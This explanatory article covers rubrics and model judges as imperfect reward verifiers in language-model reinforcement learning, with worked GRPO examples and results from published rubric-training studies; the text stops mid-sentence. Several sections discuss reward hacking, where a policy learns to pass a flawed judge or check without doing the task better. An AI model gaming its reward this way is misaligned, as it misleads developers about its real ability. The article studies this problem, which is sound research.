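# Rubrics and model judges as fuzzy verifiers in training language models to reason

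## What does it mean to verify an answer?

Developers use rubrics and model judges to grade a language model's answers during training when no program can. A rubric is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A model judge is a second language model that reads the answer and scores it. Developers turned to both after a stricter method had worked very well. In 2024 and 2025, they showed that a language model gets better at mathematics and programming when it attempts many problems, a program checks every attempt, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. A program can compare a solution to a competition problem with the known final answer, or run a piece of code against tests, but a legal argument or a medical consultation comes with neither. What is lost when a fallible judge replaces the program depends on what the strict check guaranteed and on the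 training loop around it.

### The training loop

The "policy" is the language model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts. The "reward" is the score for one attempt, and the "verifier" is whatever determines whether an attempt passes.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of training into four steps. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt. A program or a model gives each response a reward. A formula converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response did than the others in its group. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. The updated policy writes the responses in the next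 round.

One widely used version of this loop is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards typically lie from that mean.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, which is 408. The policy writes four responses, "408", "four hundred and eight", "398" and "418". A good verifier gives the first two a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean and standard deviation of these rewards are both 0.5, so each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets −1.

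The advantages depend only on how rewards compare within the group, so rewards of 10 and 0 would produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Rad and colleagues conclude from this that the loop can strengthen a kind of correct answer only if the policy already produces it occasionally.

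The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward in place of the second network, which requires more sampling. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO runs often draw far more responses per prompt than earlier methods did. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 responses per prompt.

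The GRPO formula does not depend on where the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* presented GRPO with a learned reward model, a network trained to predict how good a response is, rather than an exact check. It also explored retraining the reward model as the policy changed, because an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise a new policy. GRPO reinforces responses that score above their group's average, so any guarantee that those responses are correct has to come from the verifier.

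### Soundness and completeness

In the strict sense, verifying an answer means running a fixed procedure that takes the problem and the proposed answer and outputs yes or no after finitely many steps. The procedure is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer and complete if it never rejects a right one.

A sudoku checker has both properties. It confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the solver has not changed the printed clues. Without that last step the checker would be unsound, because it would accept a correct grid for some other puzzle. Finding the solution may take an hour, but checking it takes a minute and no ingenuity.

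A proof checker does the same for mathematics. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and the program tests that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. The test doesn't depend on what the theorem means. An invalid proof is a wrong answer even if the theorem is true, so the checker is right to reject it. The checker certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement as written, but not that the statement expresses the problem somebody had in mind. Gupta and Joshi (2026) make this point about Lean, a widely used proof checker, in *Checking the Checkers*.

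A sound checker must never accept a wrong answer, including wrong answers that nobody has written yet and ones that someone has found by searching for answers that pass. Testing a checker on a sample of typical mistakes cannot establish that it is sound.

"Casting out nines", an old schoolroom method for checking multiplication, shows how a check can be complete without being sound. You add up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit remains. For 17 × 24, the numbers reduce to 8 and 6, and 8 × 6 = 48 reduces to 3. The right answer, 408, also reduces to 3, so it passes. The wrong answers 398 and 418 reduce to 2 and 4, so they fail. The check is complete because a right answer always passes, and it catches about eight in nine wrong answers picked at random. It is not sound because any wrong answer that is off by a multiple of nine also passes, such as 417, or 480, which swaps the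 last two digits of 408. This hardly matters with a careless pupil, but the check is worthless against one who has noticed the pattern, because adding nine to the right answer always produces a wrong answer that passes.

A policy in training resembles the second pupil more than the first, even if it has no intention to cheat. Training samples many responses and reinforces the ones that pass. If some wrong answers pass and the policy produces them often enough, training makes them more common. The answers a verifier checks late in training are therefore partly a product of its own mistakes, which is why it matters so much there that a sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

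### Bounded error against any prover

A verifier sometimes needs less than full soundness, and interactive proofs offer a weaker guarantee. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and independently Babai, introduced them in 1985. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very little, which may flip coins and ask questions. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover, whatever its strategy, has more than a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

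Casting out nines, which compares remainders after division by nine, fails as a check on multiplication because a cheating prover knows the divisor in advance. The verifier can fix this by waiting until the prover has committed to an answer, then picking the divisor at random from the 25 prime numbers below 100. A wrong answer passes only if that prime divides the difference between the wrong and right answers. For answers under 1,000, the difference is also under 1,000, and no number that small has more than four different prime factors. Any wrong answer therefore passes with probability at most 4/25, or 16 percent. Five independent rounds reduce that to about one in ten thousand.

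The bound holds for every wrong answer, even one chosen to fool the verifier, because the probability of error depends on the verifier's coin flips and not on how often provers make mistakes that are hard to catch. If a false claim survives each round with probability at most q, it survives T rounds with probability at most q^T. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses this form of the bound when it applies the idea to language models. The method also works for problems far beyond arithmetic. Shamir proved in 1992 that a verifier with modest computing time can, by questioning a prover, check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even where solving it directly would take impossibly long.

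Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the verifier follows its procedure correctly and the rounds are independent. *Trust but Verify* therefore claims no formal soundness for language models used as verifiers. A model near the limit of its competence may reject valid steps, which breaks completeness, or miss a flaw, which breaks soundness. The paper examines only whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice.

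The two properties need not be equally strict. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier work on "self-proving models", in which a trained model has to convince a fixed, hand-specified verifier of each answer. The researchers require soundness against every possible prover, but measure the model's success at convincing the verifier only on average over a distribution of inputs. Being stricter about soundness makes sense because a model that fails to prove a true answer is only unhelpful, while a verifier that some prover can fool offers no assurance about any answer it accepts.

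### False positives and false negatives

Most verifiers in use are neither sound nor complete, and researchers describe them by their error rates. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier passes, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Rad and colleagues define the corresponding rates as the probability that a wrong response is rewarded and the probability that a correct response is not.

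A verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates are averages over some population of responses, so they change when the population does. For example, casting out nines, which checks arithmetic by comparing remainders after division by nine, accepts about 11 percent of random wrong answers but every answer that is exactly nine too high. A low measured false-positive rate is therefore a much weaker guarantee than soundness, and also weaker than the error bound in an interactive proof.

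During training, one mistaken verdict changes the advantage of every response in the group. The table shows the advantages for the four answers to 17 × 24 when every verdict is correct, when the verifier wrongly passes "398", and when it wrongly rejects the spelled-out answer.

| Response | Advantage, correct verdicts | Advantage, one false positive | Advantage, one false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
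| "408" | +1 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| "four hundred and eight" | +1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| "398" | −1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| "418" | −1 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

Because of the false positive, training pushes the policy equally hard towards 398 and 408. The false negative makes training push the policy away from a right answer exactly as hard as from the two wrong ones. In that case the policy will probably learn to write numbers in digits, which does little harm here but doesn't teach it to multiply.

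Whether a verdict counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted to reward. A program that compares final answers will pass a correct answer of "408" even if the working above it is nonsense. That verdict is right if the aim was a correct answer, but, as Gupta and Joshi observe, it is a false positive if the aim was valid reasoning.

### How exact checks entered training

Training with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained its open Tülu 3 models. The usual practice at the time was to train a reward model on people's preferences between responses and then train the policy against it. Tülu 3 kept the objective, including the penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but replaced the reward model with a deterministic function that returns 10 if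 the response is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm was PPO rather than GRPO.

The team assembled about 30,000 prompts. Roughly half were mathematics problems from two public collections, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). For these, the function extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. The other half were instructions with a constraint that a small program can test. The paper cites earlier work that rewarded models for correct mathematics or for code that runs, and describes RLVR as a simpler form of some of it.

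The gains were modest. For the model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 percent on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model did not improve on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5 percent. When the team added the reward model's scores to the verifiable reward, GSM8K results were worse and the average over all benchmarks was noisier than with the verifiable reward alone.

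*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method famous. It applied GRPO to a base model without first showing the model worked examples of reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses per question. The reward was the sum of two rule-based parts, an accuracy reward for matching a reference answer or passing test cases when the code was run, and a format reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags. Neither part measured the quality of the reasoning. Over 10,400 steps, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

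*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. These models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy finds ways to raise the score without doing the task better. Retraining them takes a lot of computing power, and they complicate the pipeline. The last two are engineering problems that cheaper hardware or better software might remove. Reward hacking is the soundness problem again, and more computing power may make it worse, because longer training gives the policy more chances to find bad answers that the reward model accepts.

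DeepSeek also used some learned rewards. The final R1 model had to be helpful and harmless in ordinary conversation, and no rule can score that, so the company trained reward models for it. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement-learning stage, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek sometimes lacked a rule for reasoning problems too, so when it collected worked solutions for a round of supervised training, it had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, compare some of the answers with the reference. The paper describes writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build, and says that how to scale reinforcement learning on such tasks is an open problem.

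### Which tasks are easy to verify

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), turned this experience into a general claim. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do, and Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds a prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five properties make a task verifiable in his sense:

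1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to the same problem, and does more than pass or fail them.

Wei's list fits the areas where training has gone well. Final-answer mathematics has the first four properties, and Wei notes that averaging many pass-or-fail results makes up for the lack of the fifth. There is less support for his law that ease of training is proportional to verifiability. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the field's benchmarks so far, and that most of those are easy to verify. But he also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the popular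 benchmarks were already selected for verifiability. Wei measures neither verifiability nor ease of training, so "proportional" is best read loosely.

Soundness is also missing from the list. The closest property is low noise, but that measures how well verdicts track quality overall, and casting out nines would do fairly well on it if tested on random mistakes. A task could have all five properties on the responses a policy writes today and still have a flaw in its check that the same policy finds after another thousand training steps. Training would then proceed smoothly, as Wei's law predicts, but towards passing the check rather than answering correctly.

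Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance, a point that matters more for tasks without an exact check. An answer key reduces checking a hard competition problem to a simple comparison, and a thorough set of tests lets people check code without reading it. Some claims remain harder to check than to make. For example, a novel diet takes a sentence to propose and years to test. Essays fall in between, since preparation helps only in part. Nobody can write an answer key for an essay, but someone who knows the subject can list beforehand what a good one should contain.

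## How does a rubric scored by a model become a reward?

To train a policy with a rubric, a person or a model first writes and weights criteria for each prompt. A model judge then marks every response against the criteria, and a formula combines the marks into one reward. GRPO uses this reward just as it would use one from a program that checks arithmetic. The developer's choices at each step change what the policy learns.

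### Writing the criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this pipeline that many later papers cite. One of its training prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit for amounts of dissolved salts), but the recommended starting dose is only about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast has its own risks.

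The rubric for this question has seven items in four categories. The Essential items are using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. The Important items are explaining why the first dose is only a partial correction, showing the calculation and using the patient's data accurately. The Optional item is noting that the blood values indicate severe acidosis. The last item is a Pitfall, or common mistake, in this case leaving out the risks of correcting too fast.

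Two OpenAI models wrote the rubrics, GPT-4o for medical questions and o3-mini for science questions. Each model received the question and the reference answer, with instructions to write 7 to 20 one-sentence items that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. That last requirement matters because the judge may have less knowledge than the model that wrote the rubric. A judge with no medical knowledge can check whether a response recommends about 150 milliequivalents over four hours, but not whether it recommends a safe dose. Each collection has about 20,000 prompts, with an average of 7.5 items per prompt.

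The figure of 150 comes from the reference answer, and the question does not determine it. A response that recommends 200 may well fail the criterion even if a physician would not object to it. In that case the judge has applied the rubric correctly, and any error is in the rubric or the reference answer.

Human experts write some rubrics, which is slow and expensive. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a model compares a stronger response from a teacher model with a weaker one from the policy, and writes criteria based on the strengths that the weaker one lacks. It also treats content that both responses share as probably essential, so a shared mistake could become a requirement. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses people's preferences between research reports to train a separate model that writes weighted criteria.

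In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of generating checklists for prompts without reference answers. In the first, they asked a model to turn the instruction into a checklist, which adds little if it only restates what the policy has already read. In the second, they collected responses of varying quality from four small models, then asked for a checklist of all the ways a response could fail. When they compared 50 pairs of checklists by hand, they preferred the second kind 56 percent of the time and the first kind 38 percent. Policies trained on the second kind also did better on two of three benchmarks and about equally well on the third.

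### Marking a response

The judge receives the prompt, the response and the criteria. In the simplest setup, it scores each criterion 1 or 0. The judge in *MetaRubric* (2026) must also cite specific evidence for every verdict and may not give credit for tone, headings or merely touching on the topic.

The *MetaRubric* instructions define a criterion as met when the behaviour it describes is present, even if that behaviour is a fault that carries negative points. A judge that took "met" to mean "good" would reward the fault. Gunjal and colleagues avoid this problem by rewording each Pitfall as something to achieve, such as avoiding misinformation, so that meeting a criterion always adds to the score.

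Some judges use a finer scale. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, has the judge score each criterion from 0 to 4. Viswanathan and colleagues use a scale of 0 to 100, and ask the judge 25 times and average the scores to reduce noise. If a program can test the criterion, for example whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, they average the program's result with the judge's score.

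Averaging the two scores lets the judge's mistakes affect the reward even when the program is exact. If the program finds only two Rs and the judge counts three, the response still gets half the credit. But averaging also helps when the program checks the wrong thing. One response to a request to translate a greeting into Spanish was a jumble of characters from several scripts. The program passed it, the judge working through the checklist gave it 0, and averaging at least kept it from getting full marks.

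Judges can also be too generous. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) found in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* that models small enough to run on the team's own hardware were often too lenient when they graded research plans directly. They told the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it. For each rubric item, the judge then had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as giving a detailed solution or keeping costs down, and name any that it violated. An item counted as satisfied only if the judge found no violation.

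### Combining the marks

GRPO needs one number per response. Gunjal and colleagues compare two ways of producing it. Explicit aggregation takes the weighted share of criteria that response ŷ to prompt x satisfies:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here k is the number of criteria, w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is the judge's mark for it, 1 or 0. If there is only one criterion and a program replaces the judge, the formula gives the pass-or-fail reward of RLVR.

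Implicit aggregation leaves the arithmetic to the judge:

$$r_{\text{single}} = g(x, \hat{y}, d_1, \ldots, d_k)$$

The judge g takes the prompt, the response, and the criteria d₁ to d_k with their category labels, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. The researchers rescale this rating to between 0 and 1.

A developer could also demand that a response satisfy everything, by multiplying the marks:

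$$r_{\text{all}}(x,\hat{y}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} c_j(x,\hat{y})$$

For explicit aggregation, Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric had one criterion of each kind. The response must recommend about 150 milliequivalents (Essential), explain the partial correction (Important), remark that the acidosis is severe (Optional) and warn against correcting too fast (Pitfall, reworded as something the response should do). The weights total 2.9.

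Response A meets every rubric criterion except remarking on severity, so it scores 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.897. Response B recommends a dose of 400, which is wrong, but meets every other criterion and scores 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.655. The table adds two responses to make a group of four, and shows what happens if the judge wrongly credits B with the correct dose.

| Response | What it misses | Reward, correct marks | Advantage | Reward, one false credit | Advantage |
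|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Severity remark | 0.897 | +1.32 | 0.897 | +0.68 |
| B | Correct dose | 0.655 | +0.09 | 1.000 | +1.09 |
| C | Explanation and severity remark | 0.655 | +0.09 | 0.655 | −0.27 |
| D | Correct dose and warning | 0.345 | −1.50 | 0.345 | −1.50 |

One false credit moves B from well below A to above it. It also turns C's advantage negative, so training pushes the policy away from C, which has the right dose, because the judge misgraded B.

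The weighted sum can reward a bad response even when every mark is correct. B recommends the wrong dose, yet its advantage is slightly positive. It ties with C, which recommends the right dose, because an Important and an Optional criterion together weigh as much as an Essential one. The instructions for writing medical rubrics define an Essential criterion as one whose absence makes the response invalid, but a weighted sum cannot enforce that, because meeting enough lesser criteria makes up for missing an Essential one.

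Multiplying the marks removes this trade-off, but it also discards most of the other information in them. All four responses miss something, so all four score 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the judge credits B with the right dose, B becomes the only response to pass and receives an advantage of +1.73, while A, C and D each receive −0.58. Long rubrics make groups with few or no passing responses common. A policy that meets each of seven criteria 80 percent of the time, independently, meets all seven in only 21 percent of its responses. A developer could multiply only the Essential marks, which would pass A and C and fail B and D, but then the reward would no longer distinguish A from C. Viswanathan and colleagues define an acceptable response as one that meets every item on its checklist, but they compute the reward as a weighted average.

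A judge that gives a single rating can, in principle, fail a response for a wrong dose and barely penalize a missing remark, without anyone having to choose weights. But if B gets a 7, the developer can't tell whether the judge overlooked the wrong dose or noticed it and thought it minor, and those two errors need different repairs. A single rating does require fewer judgments. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 responses per prompt, so marking 7.5 criteria separately takes about 120 verdicts per prompt, compared with 16 ratings.

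Gunjal and colleagues divide the weighted sum by the total weight to make rewards comparable across prompts with different rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula as a weighted sum without this division. The difference doesn't affect training under GRPO, because all the responses in a group share one rubric, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the total weight and the advantages are the same.

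The division does matter when the rubric score is added to other rewards. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives the rubric half of the total reward and splits the rest among format (0.2), citation quality (0.2) and use of the search tool (0.1). Goel and colleagues subtract 1 from the share of satisfied items if a plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required tags. Since that share never exceeds 1, an overlong plan can never score higher than one that meets both requirements. They added the limit because plans had grown much longer in early experiments. A longer plan has more chances to touch on each rubric item, and model judges tend to favour long answers anyway.

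### From general principles to a rubric for each prompt

Researchers used written criteria and a model judge to produce rewards before the term "rubric reward" existed. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. They wrote roughly ten principles in ordinary language. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the assistant produced two responses to a prompt designed to elicit harmful behaviour, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle. They combined those choices with human judgements about helpfulness to train a preference model, a network that scores any response, and used its scores as the reward.

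Part of the motivation was transparency. Earlier methods relied on tens of thousands of human preference labels, too many for anyone to read and summarize, whereas anyone can read ten principles. But the same few principles had to cover every prompt, and the policy received scores from a network trained to imitate the judge's verdicts rather than the verdicts themselves.

HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, made the criteria specific to each conversation. Physicians wrote the detailed rubrics, which contain about 48,000 criteria in all. A model judge applies them to score a response overall and on five dimensions. HealthBench only evaluated models, but at about the same time, Viswanathan and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues turned prompt-specific criteria into training signals. By 2026, researchers had applied the idea in other fields. *From Holistic Evaluation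 to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes uses in creative writing and long-form text, and *RUBAS* (2026) applies rubrics to the safety of AI agents.

Specific rubrics lose some of the transparency that Bai and colleagues wanted. A developer can still look up why one response got its score, but can no longer review the whole standard the policy is learning because it has too many criteria. The medical collection of Gunjal and colleagues alone contains more than 150,000.

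Several experiments suggest that prompt-specific criteria help. Gunjal and colleagues found that a policy trained with the same four generic criteria for every prompt, such as correctness and concision, did worse than policies trained with prompt-specific rubrics. Goel and colleagues studied research plans and found that removing the goal-specific rubrics lowered the share of items satisfied from 29.7 to 20.9 percent. Removing the seven general guidelines instead lowered it about as much, to 19.8 percent. Viswanathan and colleagues also used a general criterion, adding to every checklist the requirement that the response address the request directly and suit its context. Without it, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself.

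### What rubric training has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In their main comparison, the best rubric method scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a method whose judge rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Implicit aggregation did best overall. The researchers say fixed weighted sums give more control but may be brittle.

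A second experiment shows more clearly where the gain comes from. The team set aside 1,000 HealthBench prompts for testing and trained on about 3,500 of the others, which already had rubrics written by physicians. All the rubric-trained policies in the table used implicit aggregation.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
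| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with the plain rating, showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric raises the score by 7.8 points, and using a rubric written without a reference answer raises it by 8.1. Using the reference answer to write the rubric raises it by 12.0. This is less than the sum of the other two gains, so a rubric and a reference answer seem to supply some of the same information. The paper claims that even the weakest rubric method significantly surpasses rating against a reference, but the difference in this table is 0.3 points.

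Small differences between these scores deserve little weight, because the policy scored 37.2 percent instead of 35.9 in another of the paper's experiments, which appears to use the same set-up as the bottom row. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that models write better rubrics than physicians, and the paper calls the two comparable. The results do suggest that a developer with good reference answers may not also need physicians to write the rubrics.

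The same experiment gives reason to doubt that the weights help. Full rubrics led to a score of 37.2 percent and rubrics with only Essential criteria to 34.9, so the wider range of criteria helped. But dropping the category labels raised the score to 38.8. Dropping the Pitfalls left it at 37.2, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because models are poor at guessing which mistakes a policy will make. For the judge's rating, at least, the choice of criteria seems to have mattered more than their weights.

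How much the rubrics helped also depended on the judge. On a set of medical questions, they raised the policy's score from 25.3 to 27.9 percent with GPT-4o-mini as judge, from 22.0 to 26.7 percent with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and from 24.9 to 25.0 percent with the 14-billion-parameter version.

Viswanathan and colleagues started with a version of the same policy that could already follow instructions. They trained it with a different algorithm, direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in a pair more likely relative to the worse one and doesn't use a group average. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was about ten times the size of the policy. The team sampled two responses to each of 130,000 real user instructions and kept the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item.

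The policy trained with checklists improved on all five benchmarks in the study. On FollowBench, which gives instructions with several constraints, the share of responses that met every constraint rose from 71.4 to 75.3 percent. On InFoBench, the share of requirements met rose from 78.1 to 84.1 percent. Training with the same judge but no checklists instead lowered the two figures, to 70.3 and 76.1 percent. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general conversation, checklists raised the policy's win rate from 33.5 to 36.2 percent, while Skywork, a learned reward model, raised it to 44.8 percent. But training with Skywork lowered the FollowBench figure to 69.5 percent. Grading the responses against checklists took about four days on a machine with eight high-end processors, mostly because of the 25 repeated judgements.

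Goel and colleagues study the task furthest from anything a program could check, which is writing a research plan for a stated goal. The only real test of a plan is to carry it out, which can take months. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and 15 candidate criteria for a good plan. Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet cut the criteria to ten. The machine-learning part of the data has 6,872 goals for training.

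The policy was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and a frozen copy of the same model served as the judge. The policy could learn from a copy of itself because the judge could see the criteria taken from the finished paper and the policy could not. It is easier to notice that a plan lacks a mechanism for deciding when to stop revising than to think of including one.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on 402 prompts, each with about seven criteria written by experts. The policy had 4 billion parameters, and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged its responses. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. The paper reports results on held-out prompts for the best of ten checkpoints saved during training, which tends to overstate the method's performance.

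### When the evaluation is also a rubric score

Most of these results are scores from a model judge, many of them based on a rubric. A policy trained to satisfy rubrics should do well on such a test, so a higher score could mean that the responses are better, that they cover more of the points rubrics usually list without being more useful, or that the policy has learned what one particular judge tends to credit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a rubric reward is still a stand-in for the quality people want.

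An evaluation's ability to rule out these explanations depends on what it shares with the training. In the main HealthBench comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, physicians wrote the test rubrics, so the test does not simply repeat the criteria that GPT-4o wrote for training. But GPT-4o-mini judged responses in both training and testing, so a gain from exploiting its scoring habits would look like progress.

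| Study | Judge during training | Judge or rubric in the main evaluation | Evidence from outside rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Physicians' rubrics, same judge | Multiple-choice science questions |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with programs | Five instruction benchmarks | One benchmark scored by programs |
| Goel and colleagues | Frozen copy of the policy | Extracted rubrics, three stronger judges | Experts' comparisons of plans |
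| *Autorubric* | Gemini 3 Flash preview | Held-out prompts from the same dataset | One benchmark scored by programs |

The last column matters most because it gives results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers, where a policy can't score higher by pleasing a judge. Averaged over ten runs, Gunjal and colleagues' science policy was up to 7 percent more accurate than a policy trained on plain ratings. That is a relative gain, so a policy that would have scored 35 percent would reach about 37.5 percent. The gain on HealthBench was much larger, at 31 percent.

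IFEval serves a similar purpose in the two studies of instruction following. It contains instructions that programs can test, such as limits on punctuation or required words. Checklist training raised the policy's average from 77.3 to 78.6 percent, a much smaller gain than on InFoBench. After the *Autorubric* training, results held steady or improved on eight of nine types of IFEval instruction, with the largest gain, 4.5 percentage points, in punctuation. These results are good evidence that the policies did get better at following instructions, though only the kind that a program can check.

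The best evidence on an open-ended task comes from the expert evaluation in the study of research plans. Goel and colleagues recruited 25 experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, who spent 225 hours in total comparing plans by the original and trained models for 100 machine-learning goals, with three experts assessing each pair. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of the comparisons and gave its plans an average grade of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. They also rated 84 percent of the extracted rubric items as necessary for a good plan, which supports the rubrics independently of the model judge.

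The detailed ratings suggest that the rubrics taught the model more about meeting stated requirements than about writing practical plans. Experts favoured the trained model's plans in 77.1 percent of comparisons on meeting the requirements, the quality closest to what the rubric items measure, but in only 36.4 percent on feasibility and 43.7 percent on how clear they were to carry out. Training had made the plans more thorough and more complicated. One of the judge's seven guidelines covered cost and effort, and its scores on that guideline kept improving, while a stronger judge's scores got worse. The researchers stopped at a checkpoint from step 100, before the two judges' overall scores began to diverge.

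Goel and colleagues ran no such study with experts for medical research or preprints in other sciences. The relative gains of 12 to 22 percent they report there come from three stronger models applying rubrics. When those models compared machine-learning plans the way the experts had, their majority verdict agreed only modestly with the experts' (Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Such verdicts can still show which model is better overall when averaged over many plans, but they are weak evidence about any single plan.

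### What developers report about their own models

These experiments used open models of modest size, and they do not show how companies train the models they release. Goel worked at Meta, and part of the checklist research took place at Apple, but both papers describe experiments on Alibaba's Qwen models. A technical report on a released model is better evidence, and the clearest statement comes from DeepSeek.

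DeepSeek has changed its approach over three generations of models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's votes on its own answers to open-ended questions as feedback. For R1, in 2025, the company used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only briefly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops reward models that output only a score. For tasks that are hard to verify, the company assembled training data with rubrics and used a generative reward model, which reasons in words before giving a grade, to evaluate the policy's work. It still used rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify.

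In DeepSeek-V4, the judge and the policy are the same network. DeepSeek trains it with reinforcement learning both to produce responses and to grade them, and uses GRPO to build specialist models for different domains. Goel and colleagues also let a model grade itself, but they froze the judge at the start, whereas DeepSeek's judge changes as the policy does. DeepSeek says its approach makes the scoring highly robust and requires only a small, diverse set of human annotations. In its account of the reward model, it gives no figures for either claim and doesn't say who writes the rubrics or how the marks combine into a reward.

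There is less evidence about other developers. Goel and colleagues cite 2025 work by the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI as an example of using prompt-specific rubrics to train models to write. This is evidence that DeepSeek is not the only developer training with rubrics, but it is not enough to estimate how much of a commercial model's training depends on them.

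## What is lost when a judge's verdict replaces an exact check?

In the formula for a rubric reward, each mark represents whether the response meets a criterion, but during training a language model estimates each mark. The formula looks the same either way, so it is easy to mistakenly credit a judge with guarantees that only an exact check has.

### Do rubric rewards include RLVR?

Gunjal and colleagues state formally that rubric rewards subsume RLVR. Take the weighted share of criteria met, keep a single criterion with a weight of 1, and let that criterion compare the response ŷ with the known answer y. The reward becomes

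$$r_{\text{RLVR}}(x,\hat{y}) = \text{match}(y,\hat{y})$$

The algebra is right, but it proves little, because one criterion can represent any function that returns 0 or 1, including a coin flip. The paper adds that marks could also take values between 0 and 1, which extends the formula to the learned reward models that DeepSeek avoided for reasoning tasks. A developer can't use a formula this general to judge how far to trust the marks.

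Gunjal and colleagues define c_j as a function that indicates whether the response satisfies criterion j. In training, a judge supplies an estimate, ĉ_j, and the reward is wrong by

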